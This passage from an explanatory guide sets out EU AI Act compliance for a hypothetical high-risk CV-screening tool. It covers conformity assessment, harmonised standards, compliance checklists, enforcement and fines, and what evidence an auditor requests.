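4. Sign the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, which makes the provider solely responsible for its content.
5. Add the CE marking under Article 48. Software can carry a digital marking if users can easily reach it, for example from the login page.
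6. Register itself and the system in the EU database under Article 49.

Buscemi and colleagues describe two forms of assessment. One is internal control under Annex VI, and the other is third-party assessment under Annex VII by a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. Recruitment tools follow Annex VI, under which the provider checks that its quality management meets Article 17, its documentation shows compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, and its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

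A company can easily neglect to check that its development process matches its documentation. If the documentation describes a review of every new prompt, but the developers change the prompt without review whenever a customer complains, the company fails its own assessment, however accurate the tool is.

Notified bodies matter mainly for biometric systems. A provider of these systems can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. The Commission has not yet cited standards for those requirements, so such a provider would need a notified body if it had to comply today.

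Registration helps buyers because the database entry for most high-risk systems includes the instructions for use. An employer can therefore compare the accuracy statements of rival CV tools before contacting the vendors.

The Omnibus amended Article 11 so that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps can provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a small mid-cap as a company that has outgrown the SME category but employs fewer than 750 people and has a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

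SMEs can also simplify parts of their quality management if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously, only microenterprises could do this. A start-up that is 30% owned by a large manufacturer would normally not qualify. The European Union set no date for the form or for the guidelines on simplified quality management. Neither will change what a company has to prove. It must still report a recall figure on the shorter form and have enough test CVs to calculate it.

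### Duties, controls and evidence for the CV tool

The table assumes that the tool runs on the software company's servers. The figures come from the invented tests.

| Legal duty | Technical control | Evidence produced | Who holds it | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: Articles 13 and 15 | Pass marks set before testing; source checking; weekly samples | Signed test report, accuracy statement, weekly results | Software company; the employer has the statement | Fewer than 86.5% of a week's sampled results are right, or recall is clearly below 80% |
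| Consistency: Article 15 | Fixed model version; repeated scoring near the cut-off; regression tests | Repeat-run results, version history, regression reports | Software company | Clearly more than 7% of CVs move on or off the shortlist in repeated runs |
| Logging: Article 12 | Linked entries for each event; no score on screen until the entry is safe | A full record for each application; results of the reconstruction test | Software company; the employer has its exports | A reviewer has to answer "Cannot tell from this record" |
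| Retention: Articles 19 and 26(6) | Retention period that starts when recruitment ends; a stop on deletion after a complaint | Deletion schedule, quarterly retrieval tests | Whoever controls each copy of the log | A record from five months ago is missing, or full CV texts are still there after three years |
| Oversight: Articles 14 and 26 | Hidden scores; mixed queue; easy overrides; delayed rejection emails | Planted-error results, reading times, training records | Software company for the design; employer for its recruiters | Recruiters miss many planted errors, or approve long lists in seconds |

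The company should complete the last column before release. If it waits until recall has fallen to 74%, it will be tempted to treat 74% as acceptable.

The oversight evidence depends on both companies. The software company can test its interface with its own volunteers, but only the employer can find out what its recruiters do when they are busy. The contract should therefore provide for the planted-error test and specify who sees the results. Otherwise each company may assume that the other is running the test.

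### What a harmonised standard does

Following a cited harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, which an authority can rebut. If the company followed a cited standard on logging, an authority that thought the log recorded too little would have to explain why the standard wasn't enough for this tool. Without a cited standard, the company has to explain why its log is sufficient.

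The Commission appears to have cited only one AI Act standard by early December 2026, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Some accounts give 19 October, the date the Commission announced the citation, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

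CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how organisations in any sector define, run and maintain a quality management system, and includes measures on human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Because the standard applies to the organisation, the software company can follow it to show that it has a procedure for testing accuracy and a person who approves the results, but not that the tool finds enough qualified candidates or that the tool's log is complete.

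The Act is slightly unclear on whether a standard can create a presumption of conformity with the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40(1) creates the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but that duty is in Section 3. The Omnibus did not change Article 40(1), although the text it added to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. The legislators evidently believe a standard can have this effect for Section 3, and an authority is unlikely to argue otherwise.

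For accuracy, logging and oversight, the company has to show conformity directly against the Act's requirements. If a provider hasn't applied harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a detailed description of how it meets the requirements, with a list of any other standards it used. The company can use the draft prEN 18229 series in this description. It should record the date of each draft, because the clauses may change before publication.

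A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, does not prove conformity with the Act. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article by adamleonsmith, reports that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard wasn't fully aligned with the Act, so it is not among the EU's harmonised standards. The certificate may still be useful evidence that a company is well organised.

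If the standards are delayed again, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which create the same presumption. According to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex. The Omnibus lists common specifications among the delayed supporting measures, so they are not a dependable fallback for the company.

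The Commission must also issue guidelines under Article 96 on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, the last of which the Omnibus added to the list. These guidelines could explain what "appropriate" accuracy and "necessary" competence mean in practice. The Omnibus sets no deadline for them, though it gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to issue guidelines on products that also fall under other EU product laws. The guidance on Article 25 had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, and the company should check whether guidance on the other articles has appeared before it completes its file.

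### Whether standards bodies should decide

A standards committee's clause on how to test recall can affect how many qualified candidates a lawful tool overlooks, and most of those candidates will never hear of the committee. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that the Commission doesn't do enough to make the standards bodies open and accountable (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

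The rush to finish has added to these concerns. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted "an exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS says the measures reduce the number of stages before publication and have a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. The warning is serious because broad agreement is one of the main reasons to trust a standards body with this work.

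Supporters can point to three safeguards. Anyone affected in a member country can comment during the public enquiry without belonging to the national standards body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

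The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review was meaningful, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparency.

Her decision is good evidence that the process has real checks, but it doesn't settle whether a technical committee should make choices about fundamental rights. Experts are well placed to decide how to measure recall or how precise a timestamp should be, but they have no special authority to decide how many qualified people a tool may reject. If a standard includes such a limit, the Commission should explain publicly why it accepts the limit.

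The alternatives to standards have weaknesses too. Legislators couldn't write a test method for every product and keep it up to date, and if the Commission wrote the specifications, it would need many of the same experts. A provider can also prove compliance without following a standard, though a small company may not be able to afford that. A company that follows a standard is still subject to discrimination law.

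### Two sets of checks

While the standards are unfinished, researchers have tried to turn the articles into checks that a company can carry out. HR-RAI, a toolkit by Punzi and colleagues, is the closest to the CV tool. The researchers agreed on terms and a typical recruitment system with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, then turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 items with 488 guiding questions.

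At ten minutes a question, the software company would need about 81 hours to go through the toolkit once. That is reasonable before a first release but too much for every new prompt. The toolkit covers the product requirements, so the company needs another checklist for quality management, and the employer needs one for Article 26. The researchers demonstrate the toolkit on a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to future work.

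*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by Buscemi and colleagues, is meant for any high-risk system and groups the law under eleven headings. Seven are principles of trustworthy AI from an expert group that the Commission set up before the Act. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers split each heading into smaller requirements and searched standards, audit manuals and research papers for ways to check them.

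The paper classifies each check as either a control, which looks at procedures and safeguards such as whether an override button exists, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. This distinction is the paper's most useful idea. It also exposes a gap in the checks on human oversight, all seven of which are controls, whereas five of the seven checks on robustness are tests. None of the oversight checks measures how many wrong scores recruiters catch, so an employer whose recruiter approves 120 rejections in 14 seconds could probably pass. The oversight checks also include consent and opt-outs, which Article 14 doesn't require.

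The paper illustrates its checks with a real high-risk system from the automotive sector. This is better evidence than an invented example, but an illustration can't show how many defects an assessor would miss. A better test would be to plant ten defects in a compliance file, give the file to assessors with and without the checklist, and count the defects each group finds.

For now, the software company could use the questions in HR-RAI to write its file, then mark each answer as a control or a test. If every answer on oversight is a control, the next step is to test those controls.

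### Who enforces the rules

The national market surveillance authority that supervises the CV tool can examine the documentation, test the tool, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. The authority can demand the source code only if this is necessary and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. This second category excludes systems for products under Annex I, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

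This can divide the supervision of a single product. If the model supplier sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, but a national authority would still supervise an unrelated employer that used the tool. If that authority suspected the supplier of a breach, it could ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would.

Article 75a lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records and question staff. Under Article 75b, the Office can make a company's promises binding and close the case. Article 75c requires the Office to send a company its preliminary findings before it finds a breach. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover per day, for example on a company that refuses an inspection. Article 75d gives companies access to the file, within limits,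 and requires the Office to publish its decisions and name the parties.

The maximum fine for breaching the duties on accuracy, logging, retention or oversight is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for a missing supplier agreement and lower than the 7% for banned practices. SMEs and small mid-caps pay at most the lower of the two amounts, while larger companies can be fined up to the higher. A company with 700 employees and a turnover of €140 million could therefore pay at most €4.2 million. If it grew to 800 employees with the same turnover, it would no longer be a small mid-cap and the maximum would rise to €15 million.

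The fine can also depend on who supervises the system. Article 99(4) lists the duties to which the €15 million maximum applies. Incident reporting under Article 73 isn't on that list, so the penalty for a late report depends on national law. For systems the AI Office supervises, Article 75c extends the €15 million maximum to breaches of provisions not on the list.

### What to ask for, and in what order

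Suppose an auditor has two days to examine the CV tool for an employer. She should begin with evidence that may disappear, then establish what the company has promised, and only then check whether the records agree:

1. A written request to stop automatic deletion of the logs.
2. The instructions for use, the sales materials and the database entry, which show the tool's purpose, version and declared accuracy.
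3. The declaration of conformity and the date when this design first went on the market, in case the tool is exempt because of its age.
4. The test report behind the accuracy statement, with the pass marks and the full table of right and wrong decisions.
5. A list of every change since that test, with the regression results and the reasons for treating each change as substantial or not.
6. Complete log records for a sample of applications, most of them rejections.
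7. The planted-error results and the hours that recruiters spent reading.
8. Complaints, monitoring alarms and what the company did about them.

The auditor should choose the sample herself, using application numbers from the employer's own recruitment system. If the software company chooses, she won't find out about missing records. If 5% of records are incomplete, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one incomplete record, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

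Written policies are not on the list because they describe what people should do. They are more useful once she has found a fault and needs to know whether someone ignored the procedure or the company never had one.

Many signs of a weak file are contradictions that she can find without technical training:

- The test report covers the model dated 14 September 2027, but the logs name a later one and there is no regression test.
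- The company signed the declaration before the final test, or set the pass marks after it had the results.
- The documentation describes a tool that organises CVs, but the website promises to find the best candidates.
- The model supplier's invoice shows 60,000 calls in a month, but the log has 50,000. Retries or tests may explain the gap, but retries should be in the log.
- The instructions call for 143 hours of reading a month, but recruiters had CVs open for only 30. For 4,300 CVs, that is about 25 seconds each.
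- The company says that a notified body has certified its CV tool, or that it follows a cited standard on accuracy. The Act provides for no such certificate, and no such standard exists yet.

The accuracy figures may also be impossible. If 30% of the test candidates were qualified and the tool found 80% of them, it missed 6% of all the candidates. Its accuracy can't be above 94% even if it made no other mistakes, so a claim of 95% must be wrong.

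An auditor should also question a full year without alarms. If the tool's accuracy is exactly as declared, the weekly accuracy check should give a false alarm in about 5% of weeks, so the chance of a year without one is only about 7% (0.95⁵²). The tool may be more accurate than declared, or the company may have stopped checking. To find out, the auditor can ask for the 200 CVs from one week in the middle of the year, with both recruiters' judgements.
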